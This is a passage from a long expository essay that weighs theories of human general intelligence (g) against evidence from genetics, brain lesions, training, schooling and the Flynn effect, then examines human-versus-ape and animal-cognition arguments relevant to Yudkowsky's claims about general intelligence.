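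Shared genes don't prove a shared cause, because mutualism also produces them. In the earlier example, two abilities help each other with a strength of 0.2. If a gene raises the limit of the first ability by one point and has no direct effect on the second, then once both have finished growing, the first is 1.04 points higher and the second is 0.21 points higher. A researcher who compared carriers with non-carriers would find that the gene is associated with both abilities. Even if entirely separate genes determined the two limits, the genetic correlation between the adult abilities would be 0.38. Thomson's bonds give a similar result, since a gene that affects one element affects every test that uses it.

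Evidence from individual genes might still distinguish between the accounts. In the 16-ability simulation of mutualism, a gene that acted on one ability's limit would affect that ability six times as much as any other. A gene that acted through a single general cause would affect each test in proportion to that test's genetic loading. de la Fuente and colleagues found 30 regions of the genome associated with the genetic factor, and 27 of them showed no clear departure from this proportional pattern. The other three were among 24 regions that did depart from it. A follow-up, *Transcriptome-wide and stratified genomic structural equation modeling identify neurobiological pathways*, identified 76 genes that seem to act across all seven traits and 62 that affect particular traits without acting through g.

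This evidence is mixed and not decisive. Each region has a tiny effect, so failing to detect an uneven pattern is weak evidence that the pattern is even. A gene could also act on many limits at once. De la Fuente and colleagues say that their findings cannot determine the cause of the positive manifold. Their participants were all of European ancestry and lived in the United Kingdom.

### Brain damage

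A stroke or an operation can destroy one part of the brain and leave the rest intact. Thomson's critics relied on such cases, and later studies have measured where the damage is.

Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues, in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, studied 80 patients who each had damage in one area of the brain. They used scans of healthy people to map the language system and the multiple-demand system, which becomes active during many kinds of difficult task. The two systems lie side by side in the frontal and parietal lobes. The researchers worked out how much of each patient's damage fell within each system. Nobody had tested the patients' reasoning before their injuries, so the researchers estimated it from age and from a reading test that brain damage usually affects little.

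Patients with more damage to the multiple-demand system had lost more fluid intelligence (r = −0.30), but damage to the language system was almost uncorrelated with this loss (r = 0.04). The researchers also measured verbal fluency by asking patients for words that begin with a given letter. After they adjusted for fluid intelligence, language damage correlated with worse fluency (r = −0.28) and multiple-demand damage did not. The location of damage clearly matters, which is hard to reconcile with a random pool. But a correlation of −0.30 accounts for only 9 percent of the variance in estimated loss, and the study left out patients with obvious aphasia, who would have been the most informative about language.

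Process overlap theory fits this result well, because damage to executive processes should harm reasoning more than damage to language processes. A single cause located in the multiple-demand system would also fit, but damage to that system should then impair demanding tasks of all kinds. In *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, damage to the system correlated with IQ at −0.53, but did not correlate with scores on tasks modelled on everyday activities.

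The largest of these studies, *Cognition disconnected* (Sozer, Griffis and colleagues, 2026), used a much broader battery, with up to 23 tests for each of 473 patients, and calculated separate scores for g and for specific abilities. Lower g was associated mainly with damage on the left side of the brain, particularly to the white matter where the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes meet. Lower visuospatial ability, after accounting for g, was associated with damage on the right. For example, two patients did badly on visuospatial tests, but one had right-sided damage and average g, while the other had left-sided damage, low g and no specific visuospatial problem.

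Sozer and colleagues used a bifactor model, which requires g and the specific abilities to be uncorrelated. This requirement makes distinct brain maps for g and the specific abilities more likely, so the maps are not independent evidence that g is a separate thing. The location of g in the brain is also disputed. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (Cipolotti et al., 2023) compared 227 patients with 165 healthy people and found that fluid reasoning was impaired only after frontal damage, and more so when the damage was on the right. Differences in the tests could explain much of the disagreement, since a battery with many verbal tests should point towards the left side of the brain.

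In *Testing the structure of human cognitive ability*, Protzko and Colom (2021) used lesion evidence to choose between the theories. They argue that damage to one area of the cortex lowers particular abilities without affecting others, which counts against mutualism and against models in which tests share processes. They think the evidence best supports models with a separate general factor, as well as some versions of Thomson's bonds.

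Their argument is strongest against mutualism, because in the equation an adult's abilities continue to depend on one another. But the expected effect is modest. In the 16-ability simulation, an injury that lowered one ability by 30 IQ points would eventually lower each of the others by about 5 points, which would be very hard to detect in one patient whose earlier scores are unknown. A defender of mutualism could also say that abilities depend on one another while they are developing and much less afterwards. Their argument against shared processes seems weaker, because an injury should affect many tests only if it reaches a process they share.

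### Training working memory

Working memory is one of the best candidates for a single cause of g, so several research groups and companies have tried to raise intelligence by training working memory. In a typical trial, one group practices memory tasks on a computer for some weeks while another group does something else, and both take tests before and after. Psychologists call improvement on similar memory tasks "near transfer" and improvement on reasoning, language or schoolwork "far transfer".

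In 2017, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet pooled trials of cognitive training in typically developing children. Training improved performance by 0.46 standard deviations on tasks similar to those practiced (near transfer) and by 0.12 on dissimilar tasks (far transfer). Better-designed trials found smaller effects. In 2019, they and several colleagues combined earlier meta-analyses of children, adults and older people in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, which also covered video games, music and chess. After they adjusted for placebo effects and publication bias, average far transfer was zero, with no sign that it differed between types of program.

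The failure of memory training to improve other abilities undermines the training industry's claims, but it is only moderately informative about g. People who practice a memory task may learn tricks for that task, such as grouping digits into dates, without increasing their memory capacity. If so, nobody has yet changed the supposed single cause of g, and a single-cause theorist doesn't have to explain why other abilities didn't improve. Proponents of process overlap theory can make the same argument.

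Mutualism is more vulnerable to this evidence because it requires an improvement in one ability to spread to the others. As a rough estimate from the 16-ability simulation, a gain of 0.46 standard deviations in one ability should eventually raise each of the others by about 0.08. A single trial would need roughly 2,500 people in each group to detect an effect that small reliably, and hardly any trials have come close to that size. A meta-analysis can detect it, however, and the corrected estimate was zero. The remaining defense is that a few weeks of practice are too short for the benefits to spread. That is reasonable for a theory about childhood development, but it also makes the theory harder to test.

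### Schooling

School lasts much longer than any training program, and it does raise scores. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, combined 42 data sets with more than 600,000 participants. They accepted only three kinds of study, each designed to deal with the problem that more able children stay in school longer:

| Comparison | Gain per extra year of school |
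|---|---|
| People with different amounts of schooling but similar earlier test scores | 1.2 IQ points |
| People before and after a law raised the school-leaving age | 2.1 IQ points |
| Children just old enough and just too young to start school in a given year | 5.2 IQ points |

The last figure is the largest probably because those children took the tests soon after the extra year, while the others often took them decades later.

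A person's IQ score can rise by several points without a rise in g if they improve on only some of the tests. In 2015, Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary examined whether education raises g or particular skills, using data from 1,091 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and took ten different tests at about 70. They compared a model in which education raised test scores by raising g, one in which it raised particular skills directly, and one that allowed both. The model in which education directly affected particular skills but not g fitted best.

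If schooling works like this, it can raise IQ scores without changing whatever produces g. That fits Thomson's bonds and process overlap theory, in which schooling would improve some elements but not others. It is also consistent with a single cause that education does not affect. It fits mutualism less well, because skills that improve over a decade of school have plenty of time to strengthen others. However, the study was observational, and one test at age 11 cannot measure everything that led some children to stay in school longer.

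The American children in the study by Bardach and colleagues provide a second test of mutualism, which predicts that g loadings rise during childhood. Between the start of kindergarten and the end of fifth grade, the loading for mathematics fell from 0.88 to 0.84, and the loading for repeating numbers backwards fell from 0.72 to 0.60. The loadings for reading and card-sorting hardly changed overall. The loading for science rose from 0.71 to 0.78, but the children first took that test at the end of kindergarten. The loadings did not rise steadily, although most of the increase that mutualism predicts could have happened before the children were five.

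Over the same years, the loadings on specific abilities grew; for repeating numbers backwards, the loading rose from 0.08 to 0.51. Bardach and colleagues take this as support for Cattell's view that children invest their general ability in particular fields. But each specific factor rested on one test given repeatedly, so the loadings may have grown partly because children's relative positions on that test became more stable. The researchers also did not preregister the analysis.

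### The twentieth-century rise in scores

Average scores on intelligence tests rose so much during the twentieth century that publishers had to keep resetting the norms to hold the mean at 100. This is called the Flynn effect, after the political scientist James Flynn. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek, 2015) analysed 271 samples from 31 countries, with almost four million people tested between 1909 and 2013. Full IQ scores rose by 0.28 points a year, or 14 points in half a century. Scores on tests of fluid reasoning rose by 0.41 points a year, and scores on tests of acquired knowledge by 0.21. The gains slowed in recent decades.

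If a generation scored higher because g had improved, it should have gained most on the tests with the highest g loadings. *Is the Flynn effect on g?*, a 2013 meta-analysis by Jan te Nijenhuis and Henk van der Flier, found a correlation of −0.38 between a test's loading and its gain, so gains tended to be smaller on the tests that measure g better. Flynn's figures for American children between 1947 and 2002 illustrate this. The children gained about 24 points on Similarities, which asks what two things have in common, but only about 4 on vocabulary and 2 on general information, although vocabulary usually has one of the highest loadings in the battery.

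This method is sensitive to the choice of tests, because a battery contains only ten or so and swapping one or two can change the correlation considerably. In 2004, Jelte Wicherts and colleagues took a more rigorous approach, comparing older and newer generations in five data sets, and found that measurement invariance failed between them. Two people from different decades with the same underlying abilities would not have had the same expected scores on every test, so part of the gain came from changes in how people dealt with particular tests. *More than just 1 g* gives an example of how this could happen. Some fluid tests depend on finding rules, and strategies for doing so can spread through a culture.

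The rise in scores is therefore mostly not a rise in g. It shows that scores can rise a lot on some tests without rising as much on others, which all three many-cause accounts allow. Mutualism fits this least well, because under it some of the gain should have spread to vocabulary. But the rise cannot rule out a single cause of differences within one generation. Better nutrition can make a whole population taller while genes still explain most of the differences in height between people. Similarly, the rise in test scores could have a different cause from the differences between people in the same generation.

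### Do correlations weaken among high scorers?

Spearman noticed that tests correlated less among typical children than among children with special educational needs. Psychologists call this Spearman's law of diminishing returns. On this theory, extra g improves performance less and less, so able people should have more varied strengths than less able people.

*Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* describes a study of 10,535 Irish schoolchildren in which g was weaker among the more able children but still substantial. The researchers split the children into high and low scorers on one test and examined their scores on seven others. When they split by verbal reasoning, the first principal component explained 36 percent of the variance among high scorers and 44 percent among low scorers. The gap was 7 percentage points when they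 split by spatial ability and 5 when they split by numerical ability.

Blum and Holling (2017), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, gathered 408 studies from a hundred years of research. The results tended in the direction Spearman predicted, but according to *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection*, only a little more than half of the studies directly confirmed it, and critics objected that the meta-analysis left out recent studies with newer methods. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, tested British twins at ages 7, 9 and 10. The first component was always larger in the less able half, but most of the differences were not statistically significant.

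Bardach and colleagues had a much larger sample and did not need to split it. They tested whether the line relating g to test performance flattens at higher levels of g. Of 34 estimates, 26 pointed to flattening, 6 showed no clear bend and 2 pointed to steepening, both at the start of kindergarten. The bends were small. Any bend also depends on the units of the test, because stretching the upper end of the score scale can straighten the line. Nobody knows for certain that these tests measure ability in equal units.

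The stronger correlations among low scorers may also have a more mundane cause. Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, simulated people whose scores suffered from illness, low motivation or trouble with the language of the test. Someone who is ill, for example, does worse on every test that day. Such people end up in the low-scoring group and make the tests correlate more strongly there, even though their abilities have the same structure as everyone else's.

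If the effect is real, it favors process overlap theory and mutualism, because the simplest single-cause and bonds models need an extra assumption to produce it.

### What g predicts about school and work

Psychologists care about g largely because it predicts things outside the testing room. It is strongly related to school performance. In *Intelligence and School Grades* (2015), Bettina Roth and colleagues combined 240 samples with 105,185 students. After correcting for unreliable tests and restricted samples, they estimated a correlation of 0.54 between intelligence and grades, which corresponds to 29 percent of the variance in grades. The correlation can be higher with better measurement. Deary and colleagues followed more than 70,000 English children and in 2007 reported a correlation of 0.81 between g at age 11 and a general factor in the children's national examination results at 16.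 Using general factors excludes most of the noise in single tests and grades.

Estimates of the correlation between general mental ability and job performance have fallen. For two decades, the standard figure was 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. Paul Sackett and colleagues revised it to 0.31 in 2022. In 2024, another team led by Sackett found 0.22 using only studies from this century, which covered 40,740 workers.

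Most of the first reduction came from a change in one statistical correction. A company sees the job performance only of the people it hires. If it hires the highest scorers, their scores cover a narrow range, which makes the correlation look smaller than it would be among all applicants. Researchers therefore adjust it upwards. Sackett and colleagues pointed out that most of the studies had tested current employees, whom the company had usually hired without using that test. Their scores covered nearly the full range, so the standard adjustment was far too large. In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth counter that current employees' scores can also cover a restricted range, which would make 0.31 too low.

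The difference matters to employers. Suppose a company compares two applicants at random, and test scores and job performance both follow a bell curve. The higher scorer will turn out to be the better worker this often:

| Correlation | Share of performance variance | Higher scorer is the better worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 (1998) | 26% | 67% of the time |
| 0.31 (2022) | 10% | 60% of the time |
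| 0.22 (2024) | 5% | 57% of the time |

None of these figures helps to explain the positive manifold, since a summary can predict as well as a cause.

### How the four accounts compare

| Evidence | Fits best with | Hardest for |
|---|---|---|
| g in non-Western samples and before school | All four | None |
| Shared genes | All four | Basic speed as the single cause |
| Brain damage | Process overlap, or a single cause with a location in the brain | Thomson's random pool; strong mutualism |
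| No far transfer from training | All except strong mutualism | Strong mutualism |
| Schooling raises specific skills | Bonds and process overlap | Mutualism |
| Score gains mostly not on g | Bonds and process overlap | A single cause that improved over time |
| Weaker correlations among high scorers, if real | Process overlap and mutualism | None, because the effect may be an artifact |
| Prediction of school and work | All four | None |

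The human evidence slightly favors process overlap theory, mainly because of the lesion studies, though the theory has trouble with vocabulary tests and some executive tasks. Mutualism is the weakest account of adults, but the studies of adults and schoolchildren hardly cover the first five years of life, when abilities might strengthen each other most. A single cause remains possible if neither school nor training changes it, but no one has identified such a cause. The best evidence for a general factor is that it appears in nearly every population and in DNA, but the other three accounts predict this too.

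## Does human control of the environment show a general intelligence

Some writers on AI think the best evidence for general intelligence is what humans have done to their surroundings, not their test scores. People have dammed rivers, bred crops, wiped out smallpox and landed machines on Mars, while chimpanzees still live much as their ancestors did. This evidence concerns general learning capacity, the ability to learn many unrelated things, and does not rely on correlations in test scores across people.

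### The argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Humans reshape their surroundings in a huge number of unrelated domains, from farming to spaceflight.
2. Chimpanzees do not, although they are among our closest living relatives.
3. Evolution had too little time to give humans a separate inborn faculty for each domain.
4. Humans must therefore have a capacity to learn domains that evolution did not prepare them for.

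The third premise depends on dates. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees diverged about 6 million years ago, which is about 240,000 generations at 25 years each. That is long enough for evolution to produce several new faculties. But farming is only about 12,000 years old (480 generations) and writing about 5,000 (200 generations), and until recently few people could read, so reading can hardly have affected who had children. The premise is therefore very secure against the idea that each domain has its own faculty. It does not rule out a handful of new faculties that each proved useful in many domains, and most of the serious disagreement is about that possibility.

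Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a well-known version of this argument. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a human can look at both and imagine a gigantic dam with a honeycomb structure inside it. Human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, yet humans learn far more kinds of thing. Yudkowsky concludes that some set of factors in the human brain adds up to a central ability to learn. These could include new mental procedures, improvements to old ones, and size. He does not claim that there is only one such factor, or that the ability works equally well everywhere, since people learn to walk much more easily than they learn calculus.

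Yudkowsky suggests that the same few factors could help with both sailing a ship and forging a sword because the two trades have less obvious work in common. Both require people to assemble long sequences from smaller routines and to correct their movements as they make them. A brain that did these two things better would be better at both trades, and at many others not yet invented. He offers this as a simplified illustration, not as a theory of the brain.

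Yudkowsky thinks Spearman's g is mostly irrelevant. He argues that someone trying to build the first airplane would find it much more useful to ask how birds stay in the air than to correlate individual pigeons' speeds with their turning circles and extract a "Fly-Q" that predicts which pigeons fly best. Similarly, someone who wants to build a mind should ask how humans differ from chimpanzees rather than from each other. He accepts that g is some evidence for general intelligence, because IQ would probably not exist without general intelligence, but he considers the comparison with chimpanzees much stronger evidence.

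The analogy is right about the main point, but it understates what studying pigeons can show. Damage to one part of a pigeon's wing can reveal what that part does, just as patients with brain damage have helped to test theories of g. The analogy also obscures a weakness in the human case. Birds, bats and insects evolved flight separately, so an engineer can look for what they have in common. Only one living species builds spacecraft, and it differs from chimpanzees in its hands, throat, diet, length of childhood and size of social group as well as in its brain. Comparing the two species cannot show which of these differences mattered.

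### Does the evidence assume its conclusion?

One might object that this evidence presupposes general intelligence. This could mean that anyone who cites the Moon landing has already granted that humans have a general capacity, because nothing else could have produced the landing. Or it could mean nearly the opposite, that the argument is circular, because crediting the Moon landing to a single quantity called intelligence assumes the conclusion.

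A way to test both is to describe the facts without using the word "intelligence":

- One species of ape lives on every continent, flies, treats infections with substances from mold, and has left footprints on the Moon.
- Its ancestors did none of this 20,000 years ago except live on most of the continents, and its genes have changed little since then.
- A baby born to hunter-gatherers and adopted in a city can grow up to be a pilot, and a city baby adopted by hunter-gatherers can grow up to track game.
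- Chimpanzees raised in human homes have learned to use spoons and some hand signs, but not to farm or to read.

If "general capacity" means only that one person can learn any of a large number of trades, then anyone who accepts the third fact accepts that people have it. But calling this a capacity only restates the fact and doesn't explain it. The evidence for such breadth in an individual is the adopted baby. The Moon landing alone would not establish it, because hundreds of thousands of people worked on the Apollo program and none of them could have built the rocket alone. A group can achieve something complicated without broad abilities in any member, as termites do when they build ventilated mounds although no termite has a plan of the mound.

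People who say that only general intelligence could have given humans control of their environment usually mean that humans have a more powerful all-purpose learning mechanism than other animals. The achievements don't entail such a mechanism, because someone could accept all of them and credit accumulated culture, language, or a special talent for learning from others. Whether those explanations work is an empirical question, and citing the achievements doesn't commit anyone to an answer.

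The charge of circularity also fails against the careful version of the argument, because none of its three premises mentions intelligence and each could have been false. A common shorter version is circular, since it says that humans reached the Moon because they are intelligent, and that we know they are intelligent because they reached the Moon. The doctor in Molière's play makes a similar mistake when he explains that opium makes people sleepy because it has a sleep-inducing power. Yudkowsky mostly avoids this by using "general intelligence" as a name for the achievements that need explaining, which means the term cannot also name their cause.

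The charge does succeed against one addition that people often make to the conclusion. Nothing in the premises says that the capacity is a single quantity, or that it comes in amounts. Anyone who wants that conclusion needs evidence from outside the list of achievements, such as how humans and apes do on new tasks. The rival explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Young children compared with apes | A person who grew up without human culture |
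|---|---|---|
| One stronger all-purpose mechanism | Ahead by a similar amount on every kind of task | Would still master many domains |
| Accumulated culture | Only slightly ahead, before they have absorbed much | Would have few human skills |
| Specialized social learning | Ahead on social tasks, about level on physical ones | Would have few human skills |
| Language | Ahead where words help | Would lack whatever people teach in words |

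Nobody can ethically raise a child without culture, so most of the useful evidence comes from comparing children with apes and studying groups that lost part of their culture.

### Accumulated culture

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in his book *The Secret of Our Success* that the human advantage lies mainly in knowledge that groups build up over generations. On this view, humans on their own are not especially good at solving problems, and chimpanzees match or beat them on some tests of memory and strategy. Humans are better at learning from one another, so each generation starts with what the last one knew.

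Henrich's best evidence comes from capable people who lacked the right culture. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of supplies in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people had lived for a very long time. Burke and Wills ate nardoo, a fern that is poisonous unless prepared properly, but they did not follow the full local method. They grew weaker despite eating plenty of it, and both died. In northwest Greenland, an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older Inuit, and the survivors could no longer make kayaks or bows until Inuit from Baffin Island taught them again about forty years later.

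These cases show that ordinary human brains are not enough to control the environment. They are weaker evidence that humans lack a powerful general ability, since starving with a few weeks to live is a harsh test of it. But the forty years without kayaks are harder to dismiss, because the survivors had normal brains, knew that kayaks were possible and badly needed them.

Culture also helps explain why farming began so late. People with bodies and brains much like ours have existed for roughly 300,000 years but have farmed for only the last 4 percent of that time. If a general ability were sufficient, it is not obvious why they did not start earlier. Culture accumulates slowly at first and faster later, because each invention makes others possible. A defender of general ability can reply that it was necessary but not sufficient, or that the climate of the last ice age made farming impractical.

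A small difference in learning could produce a huge difference in technology. Suppose that making a kayak takes 20 steps, that one mistake ruins it, and that every expert has five pupils. If pupils copy each step correctly 99 percent of the time, 82 percent of them learn the whole technique (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82), so each expert produces about four new experts and the technique spreads. If they copy each step correctly 90 percent of the time, only 12 percent learn the whole technique, so each expert produces an average of 0.6 new experts and the technique dies out. An observer who saw one group with kayaks and another without might infer a vast gap in ability, when the groups differed by only 9 percentage points in how accurately they copied each step. The size of the human achievement is therefore a poor guide to the size of the mental difference behind it.

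However, culture cannot be the whole explanation, because the chimpanzees in human homes were surrounded by human culture and learned very little of it. Human learners must differ in some way that lets them learn whatever their culture contains, including algebra, which is not a social skill. Henrich's account therefore changes the question from how humans invent so much to how they can learn so much from others.

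### Specialized social learning

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) proposed in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* that the difference between humans and other apes is a specific set of social skills. Children are unusually good at copying, communicating, and working out what other people intend, and they use these skills to learn everything else, so a specialized talent could produce very broad abilities.

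To test this, the researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans in Indonesia. They chose children who could talk but were years away from school. Ten tasks concerned the physical world (space, quantities and causes) and six were social. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the researchers reasoned, the children should have been ahead by the same amount in both areas. Here are the overall results and some of the individual tasks:

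| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks overall** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Following a reward as it changes place | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| **Social tasks overall** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a solution after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
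| Gesturing towards a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |
| Working out what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

The children did as well as the chimpanzees on physical tasks and far better on social ones, as the researchers had predicted. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the results did not support the general intelligence hypothesis. They also cited work showing that domestic dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, so the two kinds of ability can vary independently.

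The overall figures depend heavily on two tasks with few trials. Copying a demonstrated solution makes up a third of the social average but was tested in only three trials. Without it, the children's lead on social tasks shrinks from 38 percentage points to about 20. The stick task was a single trial, and the chimpanzees, who were ten years old on average, did much better on it than the toddlers. Without the stick task, the children would also lead on the physical tasks, by about 73 percent to 67, though their lead on the social tasks would still be larger.

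Guessing also makes the two areas hard to compare. An animal that picks between two cups at random is right half the time, so if one species knows the answer on 80 percent of trials and another on 40 percent, they will score 90 and 70 percent, which halves the gap between them. Guessing could succeed on 90 percent of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones. This may explain some of the apparent equality on physical tasks.

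Herrmann and colleagues also raise the possibility that humans may have a special ability to reason about hidden causes, such as other people's intentions. They base this on the children doing better than the apes on all three causality tasks that did not involve handling a tool. Such an ability would be more general than social learning, but it would still not improve everything uniformly.

The study's bigger limitation is that it tested what toddlers can already do, while the environment argument is about what humans can eventually learn. A child who is level with an adult chimpanzee at two and a half will be far ahead at ten. Herrmann and colleagues would say that the child pulls ahead by learning from other people, while someone who believes in a general mechanism would say that its effects take years to appear. A test at one age cannot decide between these explanations, but it does count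 against the simplest view, in which the human brain is a chimpanzee brain with every ability equally stronger from the start.

### Language

Language could explain much of the same evidence. It lets people describe things that are not present, teach a method without demonstrating it, and combine old ideas into new ones. Like social learning, it could be a specialized faculty with general effects, because people can talk about anything. The children in the 2007 study had been talking for about a year, so their results cannot separate the effects of language from those of other social skills.

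Some evidence suggests that adults can reason without the brain's language system. Woolgar and colleagues found that patients with damage to that system had lost little fluid intelligence because of it. But these patients had learned most of what they knew through language before their injuries, so language may matter much more for developing a mind than for using it afterward.

The rival explanations also overlap. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, argue that social learning made general intelligence worth evolving. Large brains use a lot of energy and slow down development, and a clever animal working alone may never discover skills useful enough to make up for these disadvantages. An animal that can watch experts turns its intelligence into useful skills much more reliably. Burkart and colleagues also cite research suggesting that many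 of the mental processes behind social learning are general ones. If so, a child who learns well from others may be using general intelligence, the capacity that the social explanation was supposed to replace.

The evidence so far supports a general learning capacity in the modest sense that a human child can learn any of a great many domains. It does not support the claim that only a single all-purpose mechanism could be responsible, because a few social and linguistic skills plus accumulated knowledge could explain much of the gap. It is still unclear how much would be left for a better all-purpose learner to explain.

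### General factors within animal species

A general factor in other animals might suggest that general intelligence is old and that humans have more of it. Researchers have looked for one in two ways. Some test many animals of one species and extract a factor from the differences between individuals, as Spearman did. Others compare the average performance of many species. Burkart and colleagues write g for the factor within a species and G for the factor across species.

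The best evidence for a general factor within a species comes from mice. In most studies the first factor accounts for 30 to 40 percent of the variance, and mice that score high on it also do better on tests of attention, working memory and reasoning. Fear and physical fitness don't explain the factor. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* (Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues, 2009) found a general factor in cotton-top tamarins, a species of monkey, although Burkart and colleagues note that the sample was only 22 animals.

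The results for chimpanzees conflict. In 2010 Herrmann's team re-analyzed 15 of their 16 tasks and found no single general factor in the chimpanzees. In 2014 William Hopkins and colleagues gave 13 of the tasks to 99 other chimpanzees and found a general factor that was about 53 percent heritable. The results held up when they retested most of the animals two years later. The disagreement is partly about method. Herrmann's team sorted the tasks into domains in advance, and even Hopkins's data appear to lack a general factor after rotation, the procedure Thurstone used to get rid of g in humans.

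Herrmann's team found no single factor in the children either. Other test batteries yield strong general factors in children only a few years older, so the lack of one in chimpanzees may be due more to these tasks than to the chimpanzees themselves.

The most systematic summary, *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues, 2020), is less favorable to animal g. It covers 555 correlations between pairs of cognitive measures, which average 0.185, with a 95 percent interval from 0.087 to 0.287. Poirier and colleagues call this relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals.

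This low figure is compatible with the larger percentages from the mouse studies because those come from principal component analysis. If five tests all correlate at 0.185, the first component accounts for 35 percent of the variance, but a factor model of the same scores gives only 18.5 percent, well below the usual human figure. Noise probably lowers the animal correlations. If half the variance in a typical animal test were noise, the correlation between the underlying abilities would be 0.37. The average correlation is clearly above zero, so animals seem to have some positive manifold, though it looks weaker than the human one.

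The results of individual studies can be fragile. *Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task* (Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues, 2024) tested wild magpies and found a first component that explained 41 percent of the variance, although no two tests correlated significantly. Aellen et al. (2022) found no evidence of general intelligence in the cleaner wrasse, a fish. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* found a common factor in dogs, but describes it as only a statistical construct until someone validates it.

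### General factors across species

Comparisons across species produce larger factors. In 2006, Robert Deaner and colleagues combined nine kinds of experiment on 24 groups of primates, and a single factor correctly predicted 85 percent of the species rankings. *Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G* (Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis, 2014) used published reports of innovation, tool use, social learning, deception and foraging for hidden food, and found that one factor, G, accounted for about 62 percent of the variance. The abilities that loaded most strongly on G also differed most between species and had evolved fastest. The researchers concluded that natural selection had acted mainly on G.

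Studies that test individuals from several species side by side give less support for G. Burkart and colleagues report that *A Modular Mind?*, a 2012 study led by Federica Amici, found neither g nor G across 17 tasks and 99 animals from seven primate species. They suggest that individual scores are noisier than species averages, and that these species may be too similar in G for it to show. Both explanations are plausible, but they make it hard to say what result would count against G.

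Arden and Zietsch (2017) replied to Burkart and colleagues under a title that states their main objection, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. They were also concerned about ranking species by cognitive ability. A simple example shows why positive correlations across species are not enough. Suppose that evolution adds separate, unrelated skills one at a time, and that later species keep the earlier ones:

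| | Skill A | Skill B | Skill C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species 1 | No | No | No |
| Species 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Species 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Species 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When each "yes" counts as 1 and each "no" as 0, B correlates with both A and C at 0.58, and A correlates with C at 0.33. Every correlation is positive, so there is a general factor, even though no species has a general ability.

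Burkart and colleagues think this possibility is unlikely. They argue that specialized skills need little brain tissue, as insects show, so a collection of them should not make G rise with brain size. But G does rise with brain size, and species with higher G also show more self-control. This is a reasonable reply, although larger brains could simply hold more specialized skills. Some species also don't fit the pattern. Spotted hyenas, for instance, match large monkeys on social tasks, but there is no evidence that they are equally good at anything else.

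G is more relevant than g to the environment argument because it concerns differences between species. But these studies compared nonhuman primates only with one another, so they cannot show that humans rank higher on the same scale. The study of toddlers suggests that humans differ from apes at least partly in some other way.

### Why the argument does not depend on g

The size of g does not measure how capable a population is, because g is calculated from correlations. A correlation uses each person's distance from the average, so adding the same amount to everyone's score leaves it unchanged. If every human became able to learn ten new languages in a week, and the differences between people stayed the same, g would be as large as it is today.

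A population of identical geniuses would have no g, because g is derived from differences between individuals. But 1,000 animals that can barely solve simple mazes could have a strong g if some were healthier than others. If health and luck contributed equally to the spread of scores on every test, all the tests would correlate at 0.5, even though health is not a mental faculty. Thomson's bonds can produce the same correlations from thousands of independent elements.

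Specialization can hide general ability even when people differ. Burkart and colleagues point out that animals with general minds may have uncorrelated scores if they grew up practicing different things. Suppose three equally able apprentices become a sailor, a smith and a weaver, and each scores 90 in their own trade and 30 in the other two. Scores in any two trades then have a correlation of −0.5. A psychologist who saw only the scores might conclude that sailing ability interferes with weaving, though any of the three could have learned any trade.

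Yudkowsky's imaginary pigeon study now has a real counterpart, although it measured learning rather than flight. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons*, tested 22 pigeons on learning pairs of pictures, switching to a new rule, remembering a picture over a delay, and reacting quickly. Analyzing all four tasks produced two components, neither with all-positive loadings. When they left out reaction time, because they could not separate a pigeon's thinking time from its pecking time, the other three tasks all loaded positively on the first component. Whether these pigeons have something like g therefore depends on whether the analysis includes reaction time, a choice that doesn't affect whether a pigeon can learn to match a picture of an animal with a picture of food.

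The human advantage could still be connected to g if whatever separates humans from chimpanzees also varies among humans. Brain size is a candidate, since humans have much larger brains than chimpanzees and G rises with brain size across primates. Among people, however, Burkart and colleagues describe the link between brain size and g as relatively weak. So although brain size distinguishes humans from chimpanzees, it seems to explain little of the difference in g between one person and another.

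## How wide the range of human ability is

A well-known forecast about AI also relies on the contrast between humans and chimpanzees. In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Yudkowsky describes two scales of intelligence. The everyday scale runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein. His own starts with a mouse, followed by a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein. All four are near the left-hand end, with the last two almost touching, and the line continues far to the right, towards minds that do not exist yet. He argues that the two people have the same brain parts and differ at most by "engine tweaks", while a chimpanzee's brain differs much more from both. When he showed the drawing at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein belonged far to the right.

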